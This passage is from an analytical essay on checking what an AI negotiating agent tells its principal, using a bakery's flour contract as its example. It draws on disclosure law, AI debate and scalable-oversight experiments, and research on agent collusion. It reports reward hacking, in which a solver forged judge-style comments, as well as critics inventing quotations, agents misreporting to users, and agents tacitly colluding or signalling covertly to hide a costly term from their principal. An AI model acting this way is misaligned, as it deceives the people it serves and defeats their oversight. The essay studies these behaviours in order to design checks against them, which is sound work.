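The solicitor then meets the wife without her husband and explains in plain language that she could lose her home or go bankrupt. The solicitor must also discuss her finances with her and make clear that the choice is hers. She may still go ahead with an unwise deal.

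Unlike the counterparty summary, this arrangement has the bank supply the facts that only it has, while somebody who owes duties to the wife alone explains what they mean for her. The Lords also dealt with confidentiality. Most of the information belongs to the husband, so the bank needs his consent to pass it on, and if he refuses, the loan doesn't go ahead. The bakery's owner could likewise refuse to go ahead if the mill called its plans for the depot confidential, provided the owner was prepared to lose the deal.

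The judgment also mentions an older duty of lenders to tell any guarantor about unusual features of their contract with the borrower that make the guarantee riskier than the guarantor would expect. Lord Nicholls didn't think this was enough for the wives, because the risks that ruined them were usually ordinary. A minimum purchase is also an ordinary term in a supply contract, so a duty to reveal only unusual terms might not cover it.

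Independent advice has its own weaknesses. Lawyers for the wives argued that it was often so superficial that the system was a "charade", and that the banks knew it. Lord Nicholls didn't go that far, but he called the quality of the advice the most disturbing feature of some of the cases. A wife who gets bad advice can sue the solicitor, but the bank can usually still enforce the guarantee unless it knew, or should have realised, that she hadn't been properly advised. Ho writes that even before this judgment, parties often met the requirements of O'Brien through "a ritual reliance on formality".

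The penalty for an uninformed signature had encouraged banks to collect proof that someone had informed the signer, which is easier than making sure she understood. A mill facing a similar penalty might ask the owner to tick a box confirming that they had read and understood its summary. To keep the penalty effective, a contract could state that a ticked box doesn't excuse the mill for any cost the summary left out.

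The flour contract would probably fall outside these rules. The Lords were concerned with guarantees, in which one person takes on a serious risk and usually gets nothing from the lender in return. The rules do reach beyond marriage. Lord Nicholls cited a case in which the court applied the same principle to a junior employee who had guaranteed her employer's overdraft without limit and put up her flat as security. But he excluded guarantors whose relationship with the borrower is commercial, and a bakery buying flour at a discount has even less claim to protection.

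### Dealers that must disclose what a swap could cost

US regulation of swaps has come closer than any of these cases to requiring a counterparty summary. A swap is a contract between two parties to exchange payments that depend on something such as an interest rate. If the bakery had a variable-rate loan, it could agree to pay a bank a fixed rate and receive the variable one in return, so that its costs stayed the same when rates rose. But if rates fell, the bakery would owe the bank money, and leaving the swap early could be expensive. The bakery might sign one such contract every ten years, with a bank that prices them every day.

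After the financial crisis of 2008, Congress told the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) to write rules on how swap dealers treat their customers. The commission's 2012 disclosure rule, 17 CFR 23.431, required dealers to tell any customer that wasn't itself a dealer or similar large participant about the material risks of a swap, its main terms, and the dealer's incentives and conflicts of interest. Dealers had to disclose this early enough for the customer to assess the swap before agreeing to it.

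As part of disclosing its conflicts, the dealer had to state the swap's price and its mid-market value, which excludes the dealer's profit and costs. Suppose a customer pays the equivalent of $100,000 for a swap with a mid-market value of $80,000. The $20,000 difference is what the customer pays to trade with this dealer. A similar rule in the flour deal would require the mill to reveal its margin, which goes well beyond what the counterparty summary requires.

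Customers could also request a scenario analysis for swaps that weren't available on a trading platform. The dealer had to tell them about this right, design the analysis in consultation with them and include severe scenarios in which they would lose a lot of money. It also had to disclose its assumptions and explain its method, but could keep its models confidential. The analysis is similar to a list of the flour bill for good and bad years, except that the dealer also learns what the customer is worried about from the consultation.

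The CFTC first proposed to make the analysis compulsory for complex, high-risk swaps, but the final version required it only when customers asked. This saves work on routine trades. However, customers who don't suspect a danger need the analysis most and are the least likely to ask for it.

There is little evidence on how well these disclosures work. Dealers could use standard wording for much of what they had to disclose, and their trade association, ISDA, publishes a general disclosure statement with annexes for different kinds of swap. Customers may therefore receive many pages about the risks of swaps in general, which makes it harder to find the risk that matters for the swap they are considering.

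The mid-market value is harder to hide in standard wording, because the dealer has to calculate it for each trade. In 2023 Goldman Sachs agreed to pay $15 million after the CFTC found that it had not given customers this figure for certain same-day swaps on stock indexes in 2015 and 2016. According to the commission, Goldman had offered the swaps at times when the terms favoured the bank. With the mid-market value, customers would have seen this before they agreed. The penalty came about seven years after the trades.

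In 2025 CFTC staff said they would no longer recommend action against dealers who left out the number, and the commission then moved to repeal the requirement to give it. Large customers who get quotes from several dealers can compare prices without the number, so losing it will mostly affect customers who deal with a single bank. There seems to be no published count of how often customers asked for a scenario analysis or how many turned down a swap after seeing one.

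## What experiments on AI debate show about opposed critics

AI researchers have measured whether a second account improves people's decisions, something lawyers and regulators have mostly had to guess. The researchers used questions with known answers because they want people to be able to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. A principal judging an agent's report is in a similar position.

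### How debate works

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training AI systems by having them argue against each other. Two equally capable AIs each answer the same question and then take turns making short statements. A human judge who knows less than either of them picks the winner. The game is zero-sum, so one AI's gain is the other's loss, and each AI is rewarded only for winning, not for being honest or helpful.

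Irving and colleagues hoped that honesty would still be the best strategy, because they expected lying to be harder than refuting a lie. A liar has to defend every part of a false story, while the opponent only has to find one flaw in it.

Suppose two debaters argue about whether the flour contract could ever cost the bakery more than buying at the old price. One says it couldn't, because every tonne is 8% cheaper. The other says it could, because clause 7 makes the bakery pay for 90 tonnes even in a year when it needs 60. The first debater replies that clause 9 lets the bakery carry unused flour to the next year. The second points out that clause 9 covers only flour that the mill delivered late. The owner can now settle the debate by reading clause 9.

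The owner may have changed sides after every statement, and would have got the answer wrong by stopping after the third. But the owner never has to read the rest of the contract. The first debater would have used a better defence than clause 9 if it had known one, so the owner doesn't need to examine the other possible arguments. A debater that expects to lose over clause 7 does better to admit from the start that the contract could cost more. Irving and colleagues hoped that, after enough training, AIs would give honest answers straight away and people could skip the debate.

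They supported this hope with an analogy from complexity theory, which studies how much computing different problems require. In the analogy, the judge is a computer program that can do only fairly quick calculations. With one adviser, it can solve problems in NP, the class of problems whose answers are quick to check. With two perfect debaters, it can solve every problem in PSPACE, which most experts believe is much larger.

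For example, in a debate over how many prime numbers there are below a million, one debater states the total and the count for each half of the range. If the total is wrong, at least one of the halves must be wrong too, and the opponent says which. They keep halving the range, and after about 20 rounds the judge only has to check whether a single number is prime. The theory assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power, which real ones don't.

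Irving and colleagues also ran a small experiment in which a judge program had to recognise a handwritten digit from six pixels. It was right 59.4% of the time with random pixels, and 88.9% of the time when an honest debater and a lying one took turns choosing them. Neither debater could fake a pixel. Irving and colleagues consider this essential, since it is pointless to debate how a coin landed if nobody ever reveals the coin. The person judging the flour deal can check claims about the contract against its text, but may have no way to check claims about the mill's plans for its depot unless the mill is willing to show documents.

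### When a false case is too long to check

*Debate update*, by Barnes and Christiano, describes trials in which people debated physics problems, and a tactic that can defeat an honest debater, called an obfuscated argument. The dishonest debater builds a long argument that contains a few false steps. Both debaters know the conclusion is wrong, but neither knows where the mistake is, so the honest debater can say only that there must be an error somewhere. A dishonest debater could make the same complaint about a long argument that is correct, so the judge can't tell whether the argument is flawed.

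Barnes and Christiano illustrate it with RSA-2048, a number with 617 digits. A quick test proves that it is the product of smaller primes, but finding those primes is far harder. The dishonest debater claims that it has no prime factors, picks some number *X*, and argues that there is no factor below *X* and none above it. At least one of these statements is false, but an honest debater who could always say which one could find the factors. They don't think this example would fool a real judge. The arguments about physics were harder to tell from honest ones.

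Building an obfuscated argument doesn't take much skill. The debater looks for a claim that would support its answer and has about a 50% chance of being true even if the answer is wrong. It argues for that claim, then repeats the process. After ten claims, about five will be false, which is more than enough to prove a false conclusion, and the debater doesn't know which five.

A complicated supply contract could have the same problem. Suppose the price depends on a wheat index, an exchange rate and several volume bands, and the bakery's agent supports its promised saving with a 200-line calculation that has one wrong line. An owner who checks ten lines at random has a 5% chance of finding it. The mill's agent may judge the saving implausibly large and still be unable to show which line is wrong.

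In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) changed the rules so that a debater can win without finding the mistake in its opponent's case. One AI, the prover, breaks its case into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, gives each claim a probability of being true. The prover then has to pick a claim whose probability is wrong, say whether it is too high or too low, and defend that choice by breaking the claim down further. A prover that doesn't know where its own case fails can't reliably do this, so on average it loses. The researchers prove that an honest estimator needs little more computing power than the prover it faces.

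Some correct arguments lose under these rules as well. Take a case made of 40 independent claims that must all be true. If each has a 97% chance of being true, the whole case has a 30% chance. If each has a 99% chance, the whole case has a 67% chance. Few people could tell 97% from 99% with any confidence, yet the verdict depends on it. The proof guarantees that an honest prover can win only if its argument is stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities don't have a large effect on the conclusion. If there is no stable argument for a claim, the rules reject it even when it is true. (The first version of the paper defined stability in a way that made the main theorem wrong, and a later revision corrected it.)

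These are theorems about idealised debaters, but the bakery's owner can use the idea that whoever wants a claim accepted must make it checkable. If neither agent can work out the bill for a bad year in a few steps that the owner can follow, the owner can treat the saving as unproven and ask for a simpler contract, without first having to find the mistake.

### One adviser or two

Most experiments compare debate with consultancy, in which one AI argues for one answer unopposed, though the judge can usually ask it questions. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that anyone deciding whether to accept a single model's answer is in a consultancy. An owner who has only the agent's report is in this position. When people judge consultancies, many of their errors happen because the consultant obscures the evidence that matters.

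Early results for debate looked best when the debaters knew something the judge didn't. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) asked judges questions about science-fiction stories that only the debaters could read. The debaters could quote from the story, and software marked genuine quotes. The table shows how often judges chose the correct answer from two options.

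| Judges | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| AI models | 48% | 54% | 76% |

AI judges were more accurate when debaters were more persuasive, but less accurate when consultants were. If the same is true of negotiating agents, the more persuasive a principal's own agent is, the more the principal needs the other side's AI to explain the deal too.

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tested AI judges on nine kinds of task. Debate beat consultancy on all of them, but it clearly beat a judge working alone only when the debaters had a text that the judge couldn't see. Letting the judge read the text worked even better. When the consultant could choose which answer to defend, it convinced the judge equally often whether that answer was right or wrong.

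The owner has the flour contract, so the minimum isn't hidden the way the stories were. But an owner who hasn't read it knows as little about it as those judges knew about the stories. Reading the contract carefully would probably be better than comparing two summaries of it. The summary is useful mainly because it helps a busy owner find the clause to read.

Judges who have already made up their minds could ignore a debate. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) tested this in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* with 68 people, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. The participants judged factual claims, such as whether home-made cloth masks block less than surgical masks do. Their accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% in 448 debates, with both groups gaining about seven points, but fell from 61.4% to 60.0% in 448 consultancies.

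In the consultancies, a single confident adviser often misled the judge. In 140 of them, the judge started with the right answer and the consultant argued for the wrong one, and only 49.3% of these judges still had the right answer at the end. In another 90, the judge started out wrong and the consultant agreed, and only 18.9% of these judges corrected themselves. Debate did less harm, turning a right answer into a wrong one in 8.6% of sessions among people with mainstream views, compared with 22.9% for consultancy. Rahman and colleagues also found that people's confidence matched their accuracy better after a debate, though people were still overconfident.

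Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, recruited 507 people for experiments on subjects few non-experts know, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued over a pair of statements, and each participant judged a single dispute. Accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it. Among people who heard from one consultant instead, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change small enough to be chance. The debate group started ten points lower, so it had more room to improve. Its final accuracy of 57.6% is also not much better than guessing.

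Carro and colleagues also had people judge in small groups. When the group's answer was a vote weighted by each member's confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Group discussion of the debate did not improve accuracy, which was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after. For a large contract, a company could therefore have several people read both accounts separately and vote before discussing them.

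Results for AI judges were mixed. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that could be chance, and the small model Gemma-3-4B's fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. A principal who asks a small AI model to decide between the two accounts could therefore end up worse off than with no debate. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks, and less when it has to change a belief. If so, debate could help with the flour minimum, which the owner has never heard of.

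These results don't depend on readers being good at spotting a false account by itself, and some evidence suggests they aren't. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) found that AI models arguing for a falsehood were as persuasive as models arguing for the truth when the listener had little initial confidence. Models arguing for a falsehood did worse with people who were already confident of the truth, but 45% of the answers that people first gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong. This suggests that the owner shouldn't count on noticing when a report is misleading, though the study doesn't test whether refuting a lie is easier than telling one, because no second AI argued back.

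### When a critic helps the judge

In most of these experiments, debaters had to defend whichever answer the researchers gave them. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) used an arrangement more like the bakery's. A strong model wrote a solution to a problem and argued for it. The same model then acted as a critic, which could agree or disagree with the solution and explained why. A weaker model, which could also see the whole problem, read both and judged whether the solution was right. The consultancy version had no critic.

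The problems were 976 programming tasks and 120 visual logic puzzles, all with answers a computer can check. Elasky and colleagues scored the judges by macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores for recognising correct solutions and for recognising wrong ones, so a judge can't do well by approving everything. The table shows how many points higher this score was with debate than with consultancy. The last two columns, based on a review of the transcripts, show how often judges who reached the right verdict had worked through the solution themselves.

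| Strong model / judge | Task | Points added by debate | Judge checked, consultancy | Judge checked, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | Programming | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

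Debate helped in three of the five pairings, though the first gain shrank to 7.3 points when the judge had simpler instructions. In those three, the critic was better at telling right solutions from wrong ones than the judge was on its own, while in the other two it had no real advantage. The benefit depended on how much better the critic was at this than the judge. Being good at checking wasn't enough, since the strong model was better at checking solutions than at producing them in all five pairings.

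In the three successful pairings, the judges also treated the criticism as a claim to check, while in the other two they tended to treat it as testimony and summarise it. The gpt-oss judge checked far less often with a critic than without one. Five pairings are too few to settle which condition matters more, since both held in the same three and failed in the same two. The three successful pairings were also the most capable, so general ability may explain part of the difference.

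Most of the benefit came from rejecting bad solutions. In the successful pairings, judges approved wrong solutions 7 to 10 percentage points less often, and they hardly ever turned against right ones as a result. The critic gave them something definite to test, such as an input on which the program would fail. When critics made mistakes, they mostly approved a wrong solution. (They can also invent faults, which a later section covers.)

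Nearly all the gain came from the critic's first statement. When Elasky and colleagues removed the rebuttals, the judges' scores didn't measurably change, and their verdicts stayed the same in 94% to 99% of cases. A second AI helped when it was a critic that assessed the solution independently. Adding a second consultant instead, as one more advocate, didn't close the gap with debate on the programming tasks where the researchers tried it.

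The mill's agent meets the first condition when it explains what the contract says, but not when it estimates the chance of a 60-tonne year, so the summary should stick to terms and arithmetic. The owner meets the second condition only if they turn to the right clause in the contract. An owner who instead asks which agent sounds more trustworthy repeats the gpt-oss judge's mistake.

The result on rebuttals is encouraging for a simpler version of the check, with one summary and no replies. A company could test both conditions before relying on it. It could ask the other side's AI to summarize old contracts whose true costs the company now knows, then see whether the summaries identify those costs better than its own managers do, and whether managers who read them go on to look up the clauses.

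Two AIs may help a weak judge more by cooperating than by competing. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) has the AIs work together to reduce their disagreement to small points that the judge can check. This raised judges' accuracy by 12.9% on average and helped most when the judge was much weaker than the AIs. The bakery's agent and the mill's agent could likewise list each point where their accounts differ, with its clause number. But if both leave out the minimum, it won't be on the list.

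### What a critic learns from its rewards

Those experiments all used existing models without further training. In August 2026, Google DeepMind published results from training models through debate, as Irving and colleagues had originally proposed. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) started with a common method in which a model answers questions, an AI judge scores the answers, and the model learns to get higher scores. The danger is reward hacking, where the model learns to please the judge instead of answering correctly.

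In one experiment, a Gemini 2.5 Flash model was trained on competition-style mathematics, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as judge. The model worked alone in one version and also played a critic attacking the solution in the other. The judge voted eight times on each solution. If six of the eight votes accepted it, the solver received a reward of 0.75 and the critic 0.25.

The lone solver soon learned to cheat by adding comments made to look like the judge's. By 60% of the way through training, it did this in nearly every answer. Its accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell, even as its scores kept rising. With a critic, accuracy reached 74.7% and stayed near that level. Training on the true answers, which would not be available for most real tasks, gave 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between that result and the lone solver's peak. The two-point gain in peak accuracy is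 small. Preventing the decline is probably more valuable, because without the true answers nobody would know when to stop training.

The critics' behaviour is a reason for caution about the counterparty summary. Some critics were told to confirm correct solutions and object only to real flaws, but they were rewarded more whenever the judge rejected a solution. By late in training they rarely conceded anything and behaved just like critics told to attack. Incentives also outweighed instructions in the opposite direction. Solvers told to give wrong answers learned to give right ones, because those won more easily.

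The 1973 experiment with law students couldn't separate the effect of their instructions from the effect of their pay. Kenton and colleagues changed the instructions but kept the rewards the same, and found that the rewards had the stronger effect. If a software company trains its negotiating agents on how many deals they close, an instruction to list the costs frankly may have little effect. A general-purpose model that hasn't been trained to close deals might follow the instruction more faithfully, so the bakery would want to know which kind the mill uses.

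In early runs with no word limit, the critic learned to write very long objections and won almost every time, because the judge favoured longer ones. Kenton and colleagues had to cap critiques at 50 to 150 words. A cap would also suit the summary from the other side's AI, though a subtle problem may take longer to explain.

Extra rounds helped in one case, when Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by making it answer briefly and without reasoning first. That judge did better if the solver could reply to the critic. With the normal judge, the reply made no difference, which agrees with Elasky and colleagues' findings. An owner who can look up the clause therefore has little need for the bakery's agent to respond. An owner who can't follow the contract might benefit from a reply, but the exchange could also get heated. With the weak judge, critics made up quotations and solvers answered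 in capital letters.

### How a counterparty differs from a debater

Researchers can measure a judge's accuracy in debate experiments because they know the right answer. The decision to sign the flour contract has no single right answer, because two owners with different chances of a 60-tonne year could read the same honest summary, decide differently and both be right. The accuracy figures from debate experiments therefore apply only to the factual questions within the decision, such as whether the contract has a minimum and what a bad year would cost. A test of the counterparty summary could ask principals those questions after they read it, without grading their decisions.

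Most of the experiments also overstate how often a single adviser is wrong. A consultant usually argues for the wrong answer half the time, while the agents that Pan and colleagues tested misreported to their users in 13% of games. Suppose a critic's summary leads users to catch 60% of misleading reports but also to reject 6% of accurate ones. If 50 out of 100 reports are misleading, the summary prevents 30 mistakes and causes 3. If 13 are misleading, it prevents about 8 and causes about 5. A critic that performs very well in experiments may therefore help only slightly in practice, unless its objections are easy to check and so rarely cause a false alarm.

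A debater wins when its opponent loses. The critics that Elasky and colleagues used weren't rewarded for beating an opponent, so an AI doesn't have to be a rival to be useful. But it does have to say when an answer is wrong. The mill's agent would lose a sale by doing that, because the mill gets paid when the owner signs.

Agreement between the bakery's agent and the mill's agent is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between two debaters. If two debaters both say that the contract can never cost more than the old price, each has passed up an easy win, so the owner has good reason to believe them. The two agents give up nothing by saying the same thing, so the owner still has to read the contract.

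## How the two sides' agents could collude

If both accounts leave out the 90-tonne minimum, the owner can't tell why from the accounts alone. The omission has at least four possible explanations, and a remedy for one may not work for another.

The agents may have struck an explicit bargain. For example, the mill's agent might offer to leave the minimum out of its summary if the bakery's agent gives way on delivery dates. The offer might appear in the message log, but agents could also signal to each other in ways a human reader wouldn't notice, so a log that shows no offer doesn't rule out a bargain.

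Agents that often negotiate with each other can also collude without agreeing to. If each learns that revealing costs the other failed to report makes their next negotiation harder, both may stop revealing them, and the log would show no agreement.

The agents don't need to coordinate if the mill and the company that runs the bakery's agent both want the deal signed. The mill earns $15,000 from the contract, and the company may charge a fee for each completed deal. Each then has its own reason to leave out the minimum, whatever the other does.

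Finally, both sides may be using the same AI model, and two copies reading the same clause will often overlook the same thing, such as why the minimum matters. The owner then receives the same pair of harmless-looking summaries as if the agents had colluded, although neither is withholding anything.

### What silence is worth

Economists usually analyse bought silence with a model that Jean Tirole published in 1986. An earlier version, his working paper *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1985), describes three parties: a principal, an agent who does the work, and a supervisor who sees more of the work than the principal does and reports on it. In a restaurant, these could be the owner, a waiter and the head waiter.

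In the main illustration, a worker makes parts, some of them faulty, and the factory owner can't check them before paying. A production engineer tests a sample and reports how many are faulty. If the owner can see every payment between the two employees, he can get honest reports cheaply by paying the engineer a fixed wage, so that the engineer gains nothing by lying. He then pays the worker less when the engineer finds faults.

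The arrangement fails once the worker can secretly pay the engineer. Suppose a bad report costs the worker $300. The worker will pay anything up to $300 to suppress it, and an engineer on a fixed wage may accept far less. In Tirole's most extreme case the reports become worthless, and the owner might as well not employ an engineer. To get honest reports, the owner has to make reporting pay better than silence:

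reward for reporting > the most the worker would pay for silence

Here the reward must be more than $300. The engineer must also have to prove each fault, or inventing faults would be profitable. Tirole expects most hidden payments to be favours rather than cash. That helps the owner a little, because the person doing a favour often gives up more than the recipient gains.

As evidence that such coalitions exist, Tirole cites the sociologist Michel Crozier, who studied a Paris accounting agency and the French state tobacco monopoly. Crozier found it very hard to get information from foremen about their own shops, because the foremen mostly sided with the employees.

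In the flour deal, the owner is the principal, the bakery's agent does the work, and the mill's agent knows enough to report on it. Unlike a neutral engineer, the mill's agent has a reason to stay silent even without a bribe, because in the earlier example the mill lost $6,000 on average by mentioning the minimum. Suppose the company behind the bakery's agent would lose $2,000 in fees if the owner learned of the omission. It would pay the mill up to that much to stay silent, so the owner would have to offer the mill more than $8,000 for a frank report, over five times the $1,488 that the report is worth to the bakery.

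The bakery's agent also has a source of money that the factory worker lacked, because it is spending the bakery's money. It could accept $1,124 a tonne instead of $1,104. In a normal year, the mill would receive an extra $2,000 at no cost to the agent's operator, and the bakery's owner would still see a price cut of more than 6%.

Someone can also pay a supervisor not to look. *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) adds this possibility to Tirole's model, alongside the usual bribe for a false report. The mill's agent can't claim ignorance of a clause it negotiated, but it could agree not to work out the bill for a bad year, or not to check the savings the bakery's agent calculated. It could then truthfully say that it found no errors. The owner can prevent this by requiring the mill to give the bill for particular quantities.

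### Silence between agents that will meet again

Agents that expect to deal with each other again may not need a bribe. Suppose one agent can expose the other's omission and earn its operator $2,000, perhaps as a reward from the owner. The other side retaliates by bargaining harder from then on, which costs the first agent's operator $500 on every later deal. Write *d* for the discount factor, meaning what a dollar from the next deal is worth today, after allowing for the delay and for the chance that there won't be a next deal. The later losses add up to

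500 × *d* + 500 × *d*² + 500 × *d*³ + … = 500 × *d* / (1 − *d*)

Silence pays when this total is at least $2,000, which happens when *d* is 0.8 or more.

Suppose the bakery and the mill sign one contract a year, with an 80% chance of renewal and interest at 5%. Then *d* is 0.76, the later losses come to $1,600, and exposing the omission is worth it. But the companies that run the two agents may also negotiate with each other for many other customers. If there is a 99% chance that they will face each other again next week, *d* is about 0.99 and the later losses come to $49,500. No bakery will pay a reward that large to learn about one clause in a flour contract. How often the two software companies deal with each other therefore matters more to the owner than how often the bakery deals with this mill.

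The threat works only if an agent connects exposing a counterpart now with facing harder bargaining later. A model with no memory of earlier negotiations can't make that connection by itself. But if its developer trains it on the results of thousands of deals, it might learn that exposing certain counterparts loses money, even if nobody decided that it should collude.

If both sides use the check, their agents could find it easier to keep quiet about what the deal costs each side. When only the bakery's owner asks for a counterparty summary, the mill's agent can expose the bakery's agent, but the bakery's agent has no similar way to expose the mill's. Once the mill's managers ask for a summary too, each agent can offer to keep quiet if the other does.

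### Settlements that both sides' lawyers want approved

When an American class action settles, two sides that began as opponents jointly ask a judge to approve a deal they know more about than the judge does. A class action lets a few people sue on behalf of everyone with the same complaint, sometimes millions of people. Each member usually has too little at stake to supervise the lawyers, who in practice run the case.

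In a class action, the defendant cares about the total cost of a settlement, not how the money is divided. The class's lawyers care about their fee, so both can gain from a settlement that is small overall but generous to the lawyers. They don't need a secret agreement, because each can see what the other wants.

In *Eubank v. Pella Corporation* (2014), a case about leaking windows, the appeals judge Richard Posner explained that American judges rely on opposing sides to give them the information they need, so they are at a disadvantage when both sides urge them to approve a settlement. The settlement gave the class's lawyers $11 million, based on an estimate that it was worth $90 million to the window owners. Pella's own estimate was $22.5 million, and Posner thought even that was too high. The lead lawyer was the son-in-law of the lead plaintiff. When the other four representatives of the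 class opposed the deal, he replaced them with people who supported it. The trial judge approved the settlement in two orders of two pages each, which ignored almost all the objections. The case reached the appeals court only because some class members objected and then appealed.

The judge's duties are set out in *Rule 23. Class Actions* (2019), part of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure. Under Rule 23(e), a judge can approve a settlement that binds the class only after a hearing, and only if it is "fair, reasonable, and adequate". The judge has to consider four things:

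- whether the class's lawyers and representatives have represented it adequately
- whether the two sides negotiated at arm's length, as independent parties
- whether the class gets enough, given the risks of a trial, the lawyers' fees and how the money will reach people
- whether the settlement treats class members fairly relative to one another

The parties must also disclose any other agreement connected with the settlement. Class members receive a plain-language notice and may object if they give specific reasons.

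Some courts used to presume that a deal was fair if the two sides had negotiated it at arm's length. In 2025 a federal appeals court in New York ruled that 2018 changes to the federal rule on class action settlements had ended that presumption. Lewis, Johnstone and colleagues (2026) cover this ruling and several others in *Settlement Scrutiny in the Wake of 2018 Amendments to Rule 23(e)*, and find that appeals courts have become more willing to overturn approvals of settlements.

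These courts look at where the money goes, without waiting for proof of a secret bargain. *Briseño v. Henderson* (2021) lists three warning signs: the lawyers get a disproportionate share, the defendant promises not to contest their fee, and any part of the fee that the judge refuses goes back to the defendant instead of to the class. In another case that Lewis and colleagues describe, 1.8% of the class filed claims, worth a total of about $950,000, while the lawyers were due $800,000. The appeals court reversed the fee award.

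Collusion between two agents is hard to detect, but the bakery's owner could borrow this approach and ask what each agent's operator earns if the deal is signed, and whether the operators have any other agreement with each other. If the company behind the bakery's agent is paid only if the deal is signed, the owner has a reason to read the contract closely even when the two agents' explanations of it agree.

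### Objectors, and paying them to go away

Fitzpatrick (2020) points out in *Objector Blackmail Update* that both sides' lawyers support the settlement by the time it reaches the judge, so opposition usually has to come from class members. These objectors have a reason to speak up that the defendant lacks. But they may not know much more than the judge, according to Lopatka and Smith in *Class Action Professional Objectors*. The mill's agent would be the opposite of an objector, since it would have detailed information about the deal and the goal of getting it approved.

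Some people object to a class-action settlement only to be paid to withdraw. An appeal can delay everyone's money, including the fee of the class's lawyers, who may find it cheaper to pay the objector to drop it. Paying off a worthless objection encourages more of them, and when the objection is sound, the objector profits while the rest of the class gets nothing.

Since December 2018, paying an objector to withdraw an objection or appeal has required a judge's approval. Fitzpatrick found six requests for approval up to April 2020, and judges granted four. One approval was for a payment of $1.9 million to twelve objectors, who had at least proposed a lottery to encourage more people to claim. In two others, judges approved the payment partly because it would end a delay that the objectors themselves had caused by appealing.

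A rough count showed no drop in appeals. Computer searches of court records found 107 settled class actions with an appeal in 2018 and 120 in 2019, even though the number of settlements fell slightly. These counts include appeals by people other than objectors. But the approved payments whose size was known were close to what the objectors' lawyers would have charged for their time. That makes this kind of blackmail less profitable than when the price depended on how much the class's lawyers stood to lose.

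Objectors to class action settlements rarely win on appeal. Leary (2013), in *Study of Class Action Objector Appeals*, counted 171 appeals by objectors in three federal appeals circuits. Of the 126 that had ended, objectors had won three. In two of the circuits, objectors tended to drop their appeals before filing a written argument. The figures leave out objections that changed a settlement in the trial court and bad terms that lawyers avoided because they expected an objection. They also predate the stricter appeals decisions of recent years.

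The same trade in objections could develop around a supply deal. A rival mill might gladly explain what is wrong with the winning mill's terms, as an earlier section suggested, but the winning mill could then pay it to retract the explanation. An owner who gets such a warning should check it against the contract even if the rival later withdraws it. Fitzpatrick also suggests that the parties to a settlement could make it void if anyone pays an objector, and a supply contract could include a similar clause.

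### What AI agents have done in experiments

Most experiments on collusion between AI agents are about sellers who keep prices high. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) summarises the best-known one, by Fish and colleagues (2024). Their language-model agents quickly reached prices above the competitive level, although they couldn't communicate and had been told nothing about coordination. Seemingly innocent details of the prompt affected how far prices rose. The agents' written plans included concerns about starting a price war, much like the fear of retaliation that keeps an agent silent in the repeated case.

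A small model can collude too. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) used a version of DeepSeek-R1 with 7 billion parameters and nearly the same prompts as Fish and colleagues. The agents set prices against each other for 300 rounds. The experiment started them with the belief that prices should be near the competitive level, but they still colluded tacitly. Random noise in the market didn't prevent the collusion and, if anything, made it worse.

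*Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025) had AI agents play both buyers and sellers. Buyers opened with bids of $80 to $85 and sellers with asking prices of $95 to $100. Groups of sellers that mixed GPT-4.1 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, both from early 2025, weren't always less prone to collude than single-model groups. However, the Claude sellers were significantly more likely than the GPT-4.1 sellers to compromise with buyers. Which model the other side uses may therefore matter more than whether it differs from yours.

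These results show that agents can learn not to provoke each other without being asked to. They are weaker evidence of how often the bakery's agent and the mill's agent would both keep quiet. A pricing agent that colludes serves its own principal at the customers' expense, whereas the bakery's agent would be acting against its own principal. Pricing agents can also see their rival's price in every round and respond to it, but a negotiating agent may never find out what the other side's summary contained unless the owner acts on it.

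A limited search found no experiment in which two negotiating agents could have hidden a bad term from one side's principal, or two AI overseers could have covered for each other. Pan and colleagues measured how each agent treated its own user and the other side, but not whether the two agents acted together. A company could test this itself by putting a clause against its own interests into a draft contract, without telling either agent why, and checking before signing whether either agent mentions it in its account of the deal.

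### Rules that make collusion harder

The easiest rule to adopt is an instruction not to collude, but it may well achieve little. *Who Leads and Who Collects* describes a study in which an enforcement mechanism reduced collusion between AI agents, while a prohibition written only into the prompt did not. Each of the stronger remedies works against only some of the ways the two sides' summaries could end up misleading. The ratings in this table are rough judgements, since nobody seems to have tested these remedies on summaries.

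| Remedy | Explicit bargain | Tacit silence | Both want to close | Same blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both accounts submitted at once, unseen | Some help | Some help | No help | No help |
| Models from different providers | Little help | Some help | No help | Helps |
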